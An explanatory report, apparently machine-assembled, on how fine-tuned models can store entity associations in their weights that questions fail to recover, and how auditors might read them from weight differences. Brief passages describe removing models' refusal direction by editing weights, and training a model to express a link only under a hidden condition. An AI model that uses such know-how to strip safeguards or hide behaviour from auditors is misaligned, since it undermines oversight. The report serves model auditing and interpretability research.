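# When a fine-tuned model's weights hold an association that its behaviour does not show

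## What it means for an association to be stored but not recovered

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model on a smaller body of text. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and some of those changes link one named thing to another, such as a person to a town or a drug to a gene. Such a learned link is called an *entity association*, and it usually runs in one direction only. A plain question normally brings it out, but occasionally inspecting the changed weights turns up signs of a link that no question put to the model reveals. No single field studies this mismatch. Studies of how models store facts, of auditing, and of unlearning (training meant to remove something a model has learned) each cover part of it, and in most of them some question eventually recovers the association.

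In an invented example, a firm fine-tunes a model on four hundred short texts, mostly letters and obituaries, that place a fictional chemist, Ottilie Brandvik, in the fictional town of Sennholt. An investigator subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds a pattern that seems to connect the two names. But when she asks the model where Brandvik worked, it answers Vienna or Leipzig, or that it has no information. It never answers Sennholt, even when she rephrases the question two hundred ways.

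### What there is to inspect

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its *weights* are numbers, arranged in matrices, that are set during training and stay fixed when the model processes text. Its *activations* are the vectors it computes at each layer for a particular text.

A name often takes several tokens, and its probability is then the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Suppose that after "Brandvik worked in" the model assigns "Senn" a probability of 0.001, and after "Senn" it assigns "holt" 0.5. The full name, Sennholt, then has a probability of 0.0005. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which makes very small probabilities easier to compare. Here the log-probability is about −7.6. If the name's probability before fine-tuning was one in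 fifty million (a log-probability of −17.7), training has made it 25,000 times likelier, but a hundred sampled answers would still most likely not contain it. A *behavioural probe* is any test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including these probabilities.

The *weight difference*, ΔW, is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, computed separately for each matrix. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model runs on W + (α/r)BA, where r is the number of columns in B and α is a scaling constant. B and A together are a *LoRA adapter*, and its ΔW is (α/r)BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers in place of nearly 17 million. *Weight-space evidence* is computed from the weights without running the model on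 any text, while *activation evidence* comes from the vectors inside a running model.

### Four grades of claim

"The model has stored the link" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Training on the association changed the weights systematically | Models trained on the Brandvik texts differ in a consistent way from control models |
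| Readable association | A method identifies the linked entity from the trace more often than it does in control models | Given fifty towns, the method picks Sennholt more often than it does in the controls |
| Usable association | The model produces the linked entity once someone alters its internal state in a specified way | The investigator copies an activation from one layer to another, and the model answers "Sennholt" |
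| Recalled association | The unaltered model expresses the link under at least one stated behavioural probe | Some prompt, or some comparison of log-probabilities, brings Sennholt out |

The right control is a *sham fine-tune*, a model trained in the same way on the same entities but with the pairings shuffled or removed. Without this control, a trace in the weights is weak evidence that the model stored the association, because any training changes the weights, and the model also learned something about chemistry and the tone of obituaries from the Brandvik texts.

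A trace of fine-tuning in the weights can be reliable without revealing any names. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of benign examples and examples of compliance with harmful requests. From the weight change (ΔW) alone, they computed a score that rose almost without exception with the share of harmful examples (rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992). They also trained matched pairs of models on identical prompts, one with compliant target answers and the other with refusals, and the score separated the two. The method therefore detected what kind of behaviour the training had rewarded, but it did not look for individual facts and recovered none.

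How much an investigator can read from a model also depends on how it was trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small "model organisms", models deliberately trained to show some behaviour so that researchers can test detection methods on them. Each had one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They tuned seven training methods until the versions of a quirk showed it about equally often, but how well four interpretability methods recovered the quirk varied widely between versions. Every version must carry a trace of the quirk, because every version shows the behaviour. The study tested behaviours rather than entity associations, and its methods worked on activations, so the result bears on Brandvik only by analogy. Still, it is hard to see why recovery of a single fact would vary less.

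Suppose the association is readable, so that when an investigator multiplies ΔW by the vector for Brandvik's name, the result is close to the vector for Sennholt. The running model may never perform that multiplication. The activation at "Brandvik" may be quite different from the name's vector by the time it reaches that layer, or a later layer may cancel the result. Activations show a similar gap. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that a trained classifier can detect information in activations that the model does not use. The paper's own experiment, on three small models and 200 object names, shows that the gap is a matter of degree. After a description that left out the object's name, activations in the middle layers resembled the right name more than they resembled matched wrong names. Copying the activation at a single position, halfway up the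 model, into a naming prompt had only a weak effect, while copying the activations of the whole description had a much clearer effect.

Finally, a model may fail to use an association that it could use. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on pairs of facts (a gene's expression in the embryo, a drug's action on that gene) and then asked questions that needed both. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B, reproduced 99.6% of the biomedical facts when asked directly but answered only 12.4% of the two-step questions correctly. The researchers then copied the activation at the entity's name from one layer into another layer of the same model, which adds no new information, and accuracy rose to 50.4%. They used the correct answers to choose the most effective layers, so this figure is an upper bound on what rerouting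 can do. Because the model could answer the direct questions, these associations count as recalled under the definition above. To demonstrate the Brandvik case, the same intervention would have to work on an association that the model also failed to give when asked directly.

The grades are not strictly ordered. Recall of an association implies a trace, provided the base model and the shams do not also express it, but the association need not be readable, as the model organisms show. An association can also be readable without being recalled. In a small testbed, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes an edit to the weights that cut a model's recall of a memorised string by four orders of magnitude without changing the accuracy of a classifier on its activations.

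### Why failed questions never close the case

A model's weights and input determine its output probabilities, and chance enters only when software draws a token from them. If the fine-tuned model gives the same probabilities as the base model on every possible input, the two compute the same function, and no behaviour could reveal the change in weights. A stored association that matters to the model's output must therefore change the probabilities for at least one input.

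This argument shows that we cannot conclude from two hundred failed questions that no question would succeed. It does not guarantee that some question yields Sennholt, because the input that exposes a difference might only shift the probability of a comma.

In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) define when a simplified one-layer model knows a fact. They represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer. The fact is known if at least one context, placed before the subject and relation, makes the model predict the answer, and unknown if no context does. The context may not contain the subject, the relation or the answer, so it cannot simply supply the answer. In practice, they try prompts that begin with a few worked examples and count a fact as known if at least one prompt succeeds.

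One success is enough to establish "known", but "unknown" is a claim about all contexts, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ contexts of just ten tokens. Any actual *probe battery*, the full listed set of behavioural probes that someone ran, covers almost none of them. "No behavioural probe recovers it" therefore means "none of the probes run recovers it", which has little content without the list. The definition of "known" is also too easy to meet, because a few of those 10⁵⁰ contexts would presumably push even an untouched model towards "Sennholt". A success therefore counts as evidence about the fine-tuning only if the same context fails on the base model and the shams.

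Some weight changes really do alter no output, and an investigator needs to recognise them. A hidden layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ acts on each unit separately. Reorder the units with a permutation matrix P, so that W₁ becomes PW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂Pᵀ. Then, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) sets out,

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The function is the same for every x, although ΔW may now be very large. Refactoring a LoRA adapter, by contrast, leaves ΔW unchanged. For any invertible r-by-r matrix G, replacing B with BG⁻¹ and A with GA preserves the product BA, although every entry in the two factors may change. An entry-by-entry comparison of two adapters' factors can therefore show large differences even when the updates are identical. *W2T* (2026) removes this ambiguity by converting each update to a canonical form.

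*Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) describes further cases, one of which comes closest to an association that is stored in the weights but does nothing. If a unit outputs zero on every input the network will receive, its outgoing weights can take any values without affecting the network's output. A person could write "Sennholt" into those weights by hand, but ordinary training would not, because the outgoing weights of a unit that never fires receive no gradient. A fine-tuned model could in principle hold a perfectly legible association that has no effect on its behaviour, but this is a poor first guess when an association doesn't show.

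### Available and accessible memories

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, drew this distinction for human memory, separating what a memory store contains (available) from what a person can retrieve under given conditions (accessible). They read lists of words to Toronto high-school students, naming the category before each word or group of words, and analysed the results of 929 students. Half then wrote down what they remembered on blank lines, and the other half on sheets that listed the category names. Both halves had heard the same material, so any difference had to arise at retrieval. On the longest list with one word per category, students given the category names recalled 19.8 more words on average, a gain of 126%. The experimenters also checked for lucky guesses, which would have explained about a tenth of the gain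 on one list where the gain was small.

They concluded that we cannot infer which memories are available from which are accessible. This conclusion carries over to language models as an analogy, and *When Context Changes* (2026) uses it this way, without claiming a shared mechanism. In a modern counterpart to the cue, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives a model the first token of the answer and leaves it to produce the rest. Using a related comparison of contexts, Calderon and colleagues (2026) find in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that frontier models fail to recall many facts they have encoded.

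Tulving and Pearlstone inferred that a word had been available because a cue retrieved it. In this report's terms, those words were recalled all along, under a better probe. The investigator with the Brandvik model, however, has no such cue, and her only evidence for the link is what she read from the weights.

### Planted associations and unknown training

How far she can trust that reading depends on where the model came from. If she wrote the four hundred texts herself, she has a *planted model* and knows the right answer in advance. She can train sham models, repeat the training with other random seeds, and count how often her method finds Sennholt when the model has stored it. Most existing planted models are unsuitable for this, however. *How to train your model organism* (2026) requires such a model to reliably show the target behaviour, and a model that never names the town would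 not meet that requirement.

An auditor who downloads a model without knowing how it was trained is much worse off, because they would not know to ask two hundred questions about Brandvik. If the auditor searches the weights instead, a thousand people and a thousand towns make a million possible pairs, and a method with a false-alarm rate of one in ten thousand will flag about a hundred pairs that nobody trained. The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the base model to compute the ΔW that this search uses.

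Bao and colleagues train reference models on known objectives and locate the unknown model's ΔW among theirs. Four to eight references per objective did nearly as well as sixteen. This method works for a few broad objectives. For single facts, the auditor would have to plant associations of roughly the right kind and apply their error rates to the unknown model. But Szablewski and colleagues found differences between training methods, so those rates hold only if the unknown model had similar training, which the auditor cannot check.

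## How training can leave an association that the model does not give back

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that it better predicts each token of the training texts from the tokens before it. A model can learn to predict the four hundred Brandvik texts very well and still fail when someone asks where she worked, because none of the texts contained that question. This can happen in several ways, and more than one can affect the same model.

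### Facts tied to the wording of the training text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and generated a six-sentence biography for each. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the employer's city, always in that order. They trained a small model from scratch on these biographies until it predicted the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"), then asked it the same questions about the other half, whose biographies it had also memorised.

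The model answered 9.7% of these questions correctly. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which always came first after the name. A model five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes through the data, had the same problem. But when the training data included five biographies per person, with different wording and shuffled sentences, the same procedure reached 96.6%. New wording alone brought accuracy to 41%, and shuffling the original six sentences in five ways brought it to 70%.

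To see how the model had stored the details, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict them from its activations at different points in a biography. In the model that had read one biography per person, the employer classifier was about as accurate as guessing (around 2%) until the token right before the employer's name, where its accuracy reached nearly 100%. The model had learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". After training on the varied biographies, classifiers could predict all six details almost perfectly at the first point tested, before any of the details had appeared.

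By the time the model had to predict an employer, the name was redundant because the birth date and birth city had already appeared. The data allow 67,200 birth dates and 200 birth cities, so a date and a city together identify a single person more than 99% of the time. Shuffling the sentences removes this shortcut, because the employer then sometimes comes first, with only the name before it.

An investigator who has the training texts can still retrieve a fact stored in this way. She prompts the model with a passage copied word for word up to the town's name, and the model continues with "Sennholt". Without the texts, she would have to guess the passage.

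This result may not fully carry over to fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned their facts in pretraining and were trained on almost nothing else, whereas a model fine-tuned today has already seen many facts in many wordings, which may help it recall new ones. When the researchers added 100,000 other people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from a dataset called WikiBook did not have this effect, so the benefit seems to come from material of a similar form.

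Training a pretrained model on narrow wording seems to harm its use of a fact more than its recall. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on invented facts, using either one statement repeated in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples. They graded the answers strictly, requiring the exact conclusion the question asked for, and leniently, accepting any answer that stated the fact. The models trained on repeated statements could often state the fact but not apply it. Their lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points above their strict accuracy, compared with 3 to 4 points for the models trained on varied examples.

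Narrow wording alone is therefore a weak explanation if the model fails even a plain question about Brandvik. The explanation is more plausible if her town always appeared late in a long, formulaic obituary, because that resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's setup.

### Links that run in one direction

Suppose the letters always mention the town first, as in "From Sennholt comes news of the death of Ottilie Brandvik." The investigator's question, "Where did Brandvik work?", then reverses the order of the training text. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of reversal in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, with thirty facts in each order and thirty paraphrases of each fact. When the description had come before the name in training, the largest model supplied the name for 96.7% of new prompts that gave the description, but supplied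 the description for only 0.1% of prompts that gave the name. When the name had come first, it supplied the description for 50.0% of prompts that gave the name, and the name for 0.0% of prompts that gave the description.

The paraphrases didn't help, because each kept the original order. Including other facts in both orders didn't help either, though the model might have learned from them that such statements are reversible.

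Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 three times each, then tested for the reverse link by comparing the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same dataset. Log-probabilities often reveal a link that a model's answers don't show, but none of the twelve runs showed a significant difference, and in eleven of them the correct name was on average slightly less likely. As far as these tests could detect, the reverse link did not exist. A model's failure to answer a reverse question is therefore poor evidence that it has an answer it could give but doesn't, although the forward link may be intact.

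The training objective explains much of this. Like the probability of a name, the probability of a whole text is a product over its tokens:

p(text) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

If Sennholt precedes Brandvik in every text, the product of next-token probabilities includes the probability of "Brandvik" given "Sennholt", but not of "Sennholt" given "Brandvik". Each training step follows the gradient, the direction in which small weight changes most improve these predictions. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a step on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. A corresponding change to B's representation would help the model predict A from B later, but the gradient depends only on predicting B from A.

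Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, work this out for a one-layer model with fixed attention. Each name has its own coordinate, and a single matrix W holds what the model learns about the names. The entry W[b, a] is the amount that input a adds to the score of output b. Training on "a, then b" increases W[b, a], but a reverse question depends on W[a, b], in a different block of the matrix. In this setup b never occurs as an input, so no gradient reaches its column. They prove that the trained model, when asked in reverse, gives the right name exactly the same score as the other candidates. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes a similar earlier proof, in which the forward probability approaches one while the reverse probability never exceeds chance.

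Large models store names in overlapping vectors, so their weights do not divide so neatly into blocks. Still, the simple model predicts that a weight reader should find a clear connection from the earlier name to the later one and little or no connection in the other direction.

Ma and colleagues also created the missing connection without showing the model any reversed facts. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who belongs with whom. In the one-layer model, these sentences create positive entries from each name to itself. Gradient descent in that model is biased towards matrices with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), and this bias fills in the reverse entry.

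The two-by-two case makes this easier to see. Take the first row and column for a and the second for b, and set the two self-links and the forward link to 1, leaving the reverse link x free:

W = [1, x; 1, 1]

With the self-links, the nuclear norm is about 2.24 when x = 0 and reaches its minimum, 2, when x = 1. Without them, the norm is smallest when x = 0. Adding self-links to the training data took a pretrained model with a billion parameters from almost no correct reverse answers to 50%.

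In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to reconstruct hidden parts of each statement, so that a model sometimes had to predict the first name from the second. Most facts appeared in both orders during training, and the researchers tested reversal on facts that had appeared in only one. Ordinary next-token training left reverse accuracy near zero, even on a synthetic dataset where 39,800 training sequences showed how the relations reverse. A standard left-to-right model trained on reconstruction reached 99.5% reverse accuracy on that dataset and 45.0% on invented celebrities. When the researchers never hid the first name, both figures fell to 0%.

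So a model apparently has to be trained to predict the first name. It is less clear whether the second name must be in the context during that training, because Ma and colleagues' self-referring sentences train the model to predict the first name without it.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the activations for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart. In the left-to-right model, a linear classifier could not tell whether a step between activations led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. This suggests that the model stores the two directions separately, although a linear test cannot rule out a more complicated connection between them.

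More data does not necessarily solve the problem, since rare facts may appear in only one order even in a very large collection. Berglund and colleagues also saw an asymmetry in GPT-4's answers about real celebrities and their parents. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. To remedy this, they train on every text a second time with the words reversed and the names left intact.

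The investigator can recover the association by asking the question in the trained order. If she has a list of fifty candidate towns, she can ask "Which chemist worked in …?" once for each town and see whether Brandvik's name comes up. This takes fifty questions, fewer than the two hundred rephrasings she has already tried in the reverse order.

### Answers displaced by later training

A model may learn an association, answer questions about it correctly, and then stop answering correctly after it learns something else. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next. After the twentieth fact, they asked about the first nineteen. Strict accuracy was 1% when they had taught every fact with repeated statements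 and 46% when they had taught every fact with varied examples. On a second set of facts, the accuracies were 2.9% and 36.8%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model one of 24 original facts and then ten later ones. They varied the training for the original fact and the later facts independently, and the training for the later facts mattered more.

| Training of the original fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
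|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Later training on a narrow, repetitive batch of examples unrelated to chemists can therefore stop a model from giving the answer, even if the Brandvik texts were excellent. However, part of the difference may come from the size of the updates, since O'Neill and colleagues note that repeating one sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples.

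In the run of twenty repeated facts, the model failed every question under strict grading for 54 fact–seed pairs (each pair is one fact in one of three runs with different random seeds). For each pair, the researchers compared the log-probability of a standard sentence stating the fact before the model learned it, immediately afterwards, and at the end. In the median case, 69% of the original gain remained. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from a fact the model learned later. The newer facts seem to have displaced the older ones without removing all of their effect.

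Because the gain is on a logarithmic scale, a sentence that keeps 69% of it can be far likelier than before training and still far less likely than just after the model learned it. Suppose learning a fact raised the log-probability of its sentence from −40 to −10. With 69% of the gain left, the value is −19.3. The sentence is then about a billion times likelier than before the model learned the fact, but about 11,000 times less likely than immediately afterwards. When the model has to answer, it could therefore produce a newer sentence instead.

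Log-probability is a behavioural measure. If the remaining gain in these 54 cases reflects the fact itself, the model is recalling associations that the question-and-answer tests missed, rather than holding them in its weights without showing them in its behaviour.

That condition needs checking, because training on the Zorvathine sentence could make its phrasing more familiar as well as link the metal to its melting behaviour. Comparing the sentence with one that gives Zorvathine another invented property would help separate these two effects. O'Neill and colleagues caution that their evidence for lost access rests on one sentence per fact, and they did not test whether the answers could be decoded from the model's activations.

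For the weights, successive merging has a simple consequence. If Δ₁ is the update for the first fact, the final matrix is

W₂₀ = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₀.

Apart from rounding, the first update, Δ₁, remains a term in the sum of the twenty updates. Later updates can hide its effect only by cancelling it or by changing how the rest of the model responds. An investigator with a copy of Δ₁ could check for cancellation, but an auditor with only the sum cannot easily separate the updates.

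O'Neill and colleagues tested whether overlap between adapters explained the forgetting that remained even with varied examples. They added a penalty that reduced the overlap between the adapters' input directions from an already low 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on questions that required the model to apply earlier facts or combine them with other knowledge hardly changed, going from 44.4% to 46.7%. Simple overlap between adapters is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining forgetting.

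Later training can also restore an old behaviour while leaving the weight change that suppressed it almost untouched. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models so that they would stop refusing harmful requests. They first found a direction d in the activations that distinguished requests the models normally refused from harmless ones. In three of the models they then removed this direction from every matrix that writes to the activations,

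W′ = W − ddᵀW,

and in the other two they reduced it by amounts that varied between layers. The average refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of the edited models on a general collection of instructions and answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals. The refusal rate rose back to 61%, but only about 1% of the component removed by the edit returned. Across all twenty runs, which included a second type of edit and a second type of training, recovery in the weights did not correlate significantly with recovery in behaviour (r = 0.23, p = 0.32). The same fine-tuning barely changed refusal rates in unedited models, so the increase was a response to the edit.

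An auditor who compared these weights with the originals would find the edit almost intact and might wrongly conclude that the models still complied. The study concerns a broad behaviour that the models had before the edit, so the result might differ for a single invented fact. It also does not explain how the refusals came back. In four of the five models, refusals stayed below their original rate, so the edit was still partly visible in their behaviour.

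When later training has displaced an association, the best first test is to compare the log-probability of the original statement with that of matched false statements, and with its log-probability under the base model. Further training can also test what remains of the association, but it changes the model being studied.

### A name that does not lead to the fact

To answer a question about Brandvik, a model has to recognise the name and then retrieve what it has stored about her. If the first step fails, every fact about her becomes hard to retrieve, even if the weights that hold those facts are undamaged.

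Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that perform the first step. A neuron here is a unit that responds to a pattern in the model's activations and adds a fixed vector to them in proportion to its response. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, the researchers ran prompts about different attributes ("The origin of Donald Trump", "The role of Donald Trump") and scored every neuron by

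S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

where z is the neuron's activation at the name, measured relative to its usual activation. A high score means that the neuron responds both strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities.

Next they multiplied the activation of the Obama neuron by −3, and the model's recall of facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale where zero is the recall expected for an unfamiliar name. Recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed the researchers' tests for this kind of selective loss.

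They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X" and switching on the entity's neuron at that position. They used 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present. The first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron. The researchers chose the intervention strength separately for each entity, which probably inflates the 63.3% figure. Even so, switching on one neuron was often enough to give the model access to facts stored elsewhere.

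This experiment was done on a running model, so it does not show that training ever breaks the route in this way. Instruction tuning left the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B nearly unchanged, and the causal evidence was weaker in the other model families. The neurons are also less specific to one entity than the Obama example suggests, since Madrid shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. For an invented chemist, it is more likely that fine-tuning never built a reliable route from her name, though no experiment here tests that. On Dai and colleagues' two-step questions, the model failed at a later stage, where it stored facts in layers that its reasoning did not use.

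If the problem is the route from the name to the fact, two hundred rephrasings that all contain "Brandvik" are much weaker evidence than they appear, because they can all fail for the same reason. Changing the spelling may not help, since misspellings, acronyms and translations mostly led to the same neuron in the examples that Yona and colleagues examined. Describing her by her discoveries or her teachers, without the name, has a better chance of reaching the fact by another route. So far, though, only the internal intervention has been shown to work, so this would be a usable association rather than a recalled one.

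### A condition that the tester does not supply

A model can learn the context in which an association appears along with the association. If every Brandvik text is in the same language, has the same layout and follows the same instruction, training improves predictions in that setting but may barely change answers in others. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar dependence on wording, but here the answers may depend on something unrelated to the sentence that contains the fact.

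A developer can also create this dependence deliberately, by training the model to express the link in one setting and avoid it in others. Log-probabilities measured in those other settings may then be misleading, because training has made the linked name less likely there. If a name is clearly less likely than in the base model, that would be a reason to look further.

The closest experimental evidence concerns tasks that models seemed to have forgotten, rather than links between entities. O'Neill and colleagues describe 2024 work by Kotha and colleagues, who proposed that fine-tuning makes a model too likely to treat a prompt as one of the tasks it was just trained on. The older behaviour returned when prompts were less like the fine-tuning data. In a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, models regained performance on earlier tasks when the prompt included part of a line of reasoning, or even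 a meaningless string at the end.

Testing every possible condition is difficult because there are so many. With thirty candidates, running the two hundred questions under each one takes 6,000 questions. If the association appears only when two of the conditions hold at once, testing all 435 pairs takes another 87,000. Prompts that imitate the training texts as closely as possible are a better starting point, since they may supply the condition before anyone has identified it.

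### Weight evidence and probes for each cause

Most of the middle column below is inference, because few of these experiments examined the weights directly.

| Cause | Expected weight evidence | Probe most likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The fact depends on the training wording | A trace of the training, but a weak connection from the name itself; the stronger connection runs from the words and details that preceded the town | The original passage, copied word for word up to the town |
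| The question runs against the trained order | A connection from the earlier name to the later one, with little or nothing in return | A question in the trained order, repeated for each candidate if necessary |
| Later training displaced the answer | The earlier update largely intact, but mixed with later ones that may dominate the total | The log-probability of the original statement, compared with matched false statements and the base model |
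| The name does not lead to the fact | A connection in the layers that store the fact, with a weak or unusual response to the name in early layers | A description that leaves out the name (untested); an internal intervention has worked |
| The association needs an unknown condition | Possibly the same as for an ordinary association, perhaps with an additional connection from the condition | Prompts that match the training texts in language, layout and instructions |

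## Reading an association from the weights

An investigator who has both the base and fine-tuned models can look for a link between Brandvik and Sennholt without querying the fine-tuned one. She subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, splits the difference into its main directions, translates the output directions into words, and scores candidate pairs of names. These steps are ordinary linear algebra, but knowing whether a high score means anything is much harder, and most published work on reading weights concerns topics and behaviours rather than single facts.

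### From two sets of weights to a list of words

Subtraction requires the exact base model, in the same numerical format. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values lie 0.4 to 0.8% apart, so a very small change can disappear when a developer saves the trained weights. A separate LoRA adapter requires no subtraction, because (α/r)BA is already the change in the weights.

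The second step is a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are perpendicular unit vectors in the matrix's input space, and the u's are perpendicular unit vectors in its output space. The singular values σ, sorted from largest to smallest, give the strength of each piece. For an input x, the update adds

ΔW x = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

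to the layer's output. So v₁ picks out the inputs to which the first piece responds, and u₁ is what that piece adds in response.

For adapters, *W2T* gives a shortcut that never multiplies out the full matrix. Write B as Q_B R_B and Aᵀ as Q_A R_A, where each Q has perpendicular unit columns. Then

BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ,

and only the r-by-r matrix in the middle needs decomposing. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 8, the cost is on the order of half a million operations, compared with 134 million for forming BA. The pieces depend only on the product BA. One ambiguity remains, since flipping the signs of u and v together changes nothing. (Pieces of exactly equal strength can also mix.)

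*W2T* then trains a network to predict an adapter's properties from these pieces. For attributes, the score is the chance that the network ranks an adapter with the attribute above one without it, so guessing gives 50%. On adapters that taught an image generator faces with chosen attributes, the network scored 89.6%, while three networks that took the raw factors B and A scored between 49% and 61%. On language-model adapters, each trained on texts expressing selected emotions, it scored only 61.3%. On another set of language-model adapters, however, it predicted the adapters' scores on a science test almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). An adapter's performance was apparently much easier to read from its weights than what its training texts were about.

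The third step is to find the tokens that correspond to each direction. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector, the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of this vector with each token's output vector to get the token's *logit*, which it converts into a probability. Two matrices in each layer write to the stream, the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the feed-forward block (the *down-projection*). Their u's are therefore in the same space as the tokens' output vectors, and the investigator can rank the tokens by their dot products with u. She should read both ends of the list, because the sign of u is arbitrary.

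The list of tokens is sometimes interpretable. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that made Gemma 3 12B prefer safe options to risky ones, and projected the average vector that the adapter added. The top ten tokens included "lowering", "cautious" and the Chinese for "reduce", along with the apparently unrelated "clarinet". For adapters trained on other tasks, including one that taught the model about a city under a code name, the projection gave nothing interpretable.

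### Scoring a pair of names

A vocabulary list describes only outputs, whereas an association has an input as well. Let x_a be the vector that represents entity a at the input of a matrix W, and let w_b be the output vector of entity b. The base model adds W x_a to the residual stream and the fine-tuned model adds (W + ΔW)x_a, so the difference is ΔW x_a. If that difference reaches the end of the model unaltered, the logit of b changes by

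s(a, b) = w_b · ΔW x_a.

This is the *direct-path score*. Substituting the decomposition shows what makes it large:

s(a, b) = σ₁(w_b·u₁)(v₁·x_a) + σ₂(w_b·u₂)(v₂·x_a) + …

A pair scores highly when a strong piece both responds to a and adds something close to b. Two matrix multiplications are enough to score a thousand people against a thousand towns.

A rank-one update, with a single piece, is small enough to work by hand. Take three dimensions and let

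σ = 2, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), u = (0, 0.8, 0.6).

Multiplying these out gives

ΔW = [0, 0, 0; 0.96, 1.28, 0; 0.72, 0.96, 0].

Let the input vectors be (1, 1, 0) for Brandvik and (1, −0.5, 1) for Halloran, another invented chemist. Let the output vectors be (0, 1, 1) for Sennholt and (1, 0.5, −0.5) for Vienna. For Brandvik, ΔW x_a = (0, 2.24, 1.68). The dot product of this result with Sennholt's vector is 2.24 + 1.68 = 3.92, and with Vienna's it is 1.12 − 0.84 = 0.28.

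| | Sennholt | Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| Brandvik | 3.92 | 0.28 |
| Halloran | 0.56 | 0.04 |

If the update acted only through the direct path, it would make Sennholt about 38 times more likely relative to Vienna after Brandvik's name (e^3.64, where 3.64 is the difference between the two scores).

But Halloran's row has the same order. In a rank-one update, each score is the product of a number that depends on the person (v·x_a) and a number that depends on the town (σ w_b·u). The towns therefore rank in the same order for everyone whose first number is positive, and in reverse for everyone whose first number is negative. So the top score in Brandvik's row could mean that she worked in Sennholt, or only that the update raises Sennholt's score the most after names in general.

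Subtracting each row's average and each column's average, then adding back the overall average, removes these general preferences. For Brandvik and Sennholt this gives

3.92 − 2.10 − 2.24 + 1.20 = 0.78,

so most of the original 3.92 came from Brandvik's strong response to the update and from Sennholt's general advantage. With hundreds of names on each side, the adjusted score is the better one to rank.

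### What the direct path omits

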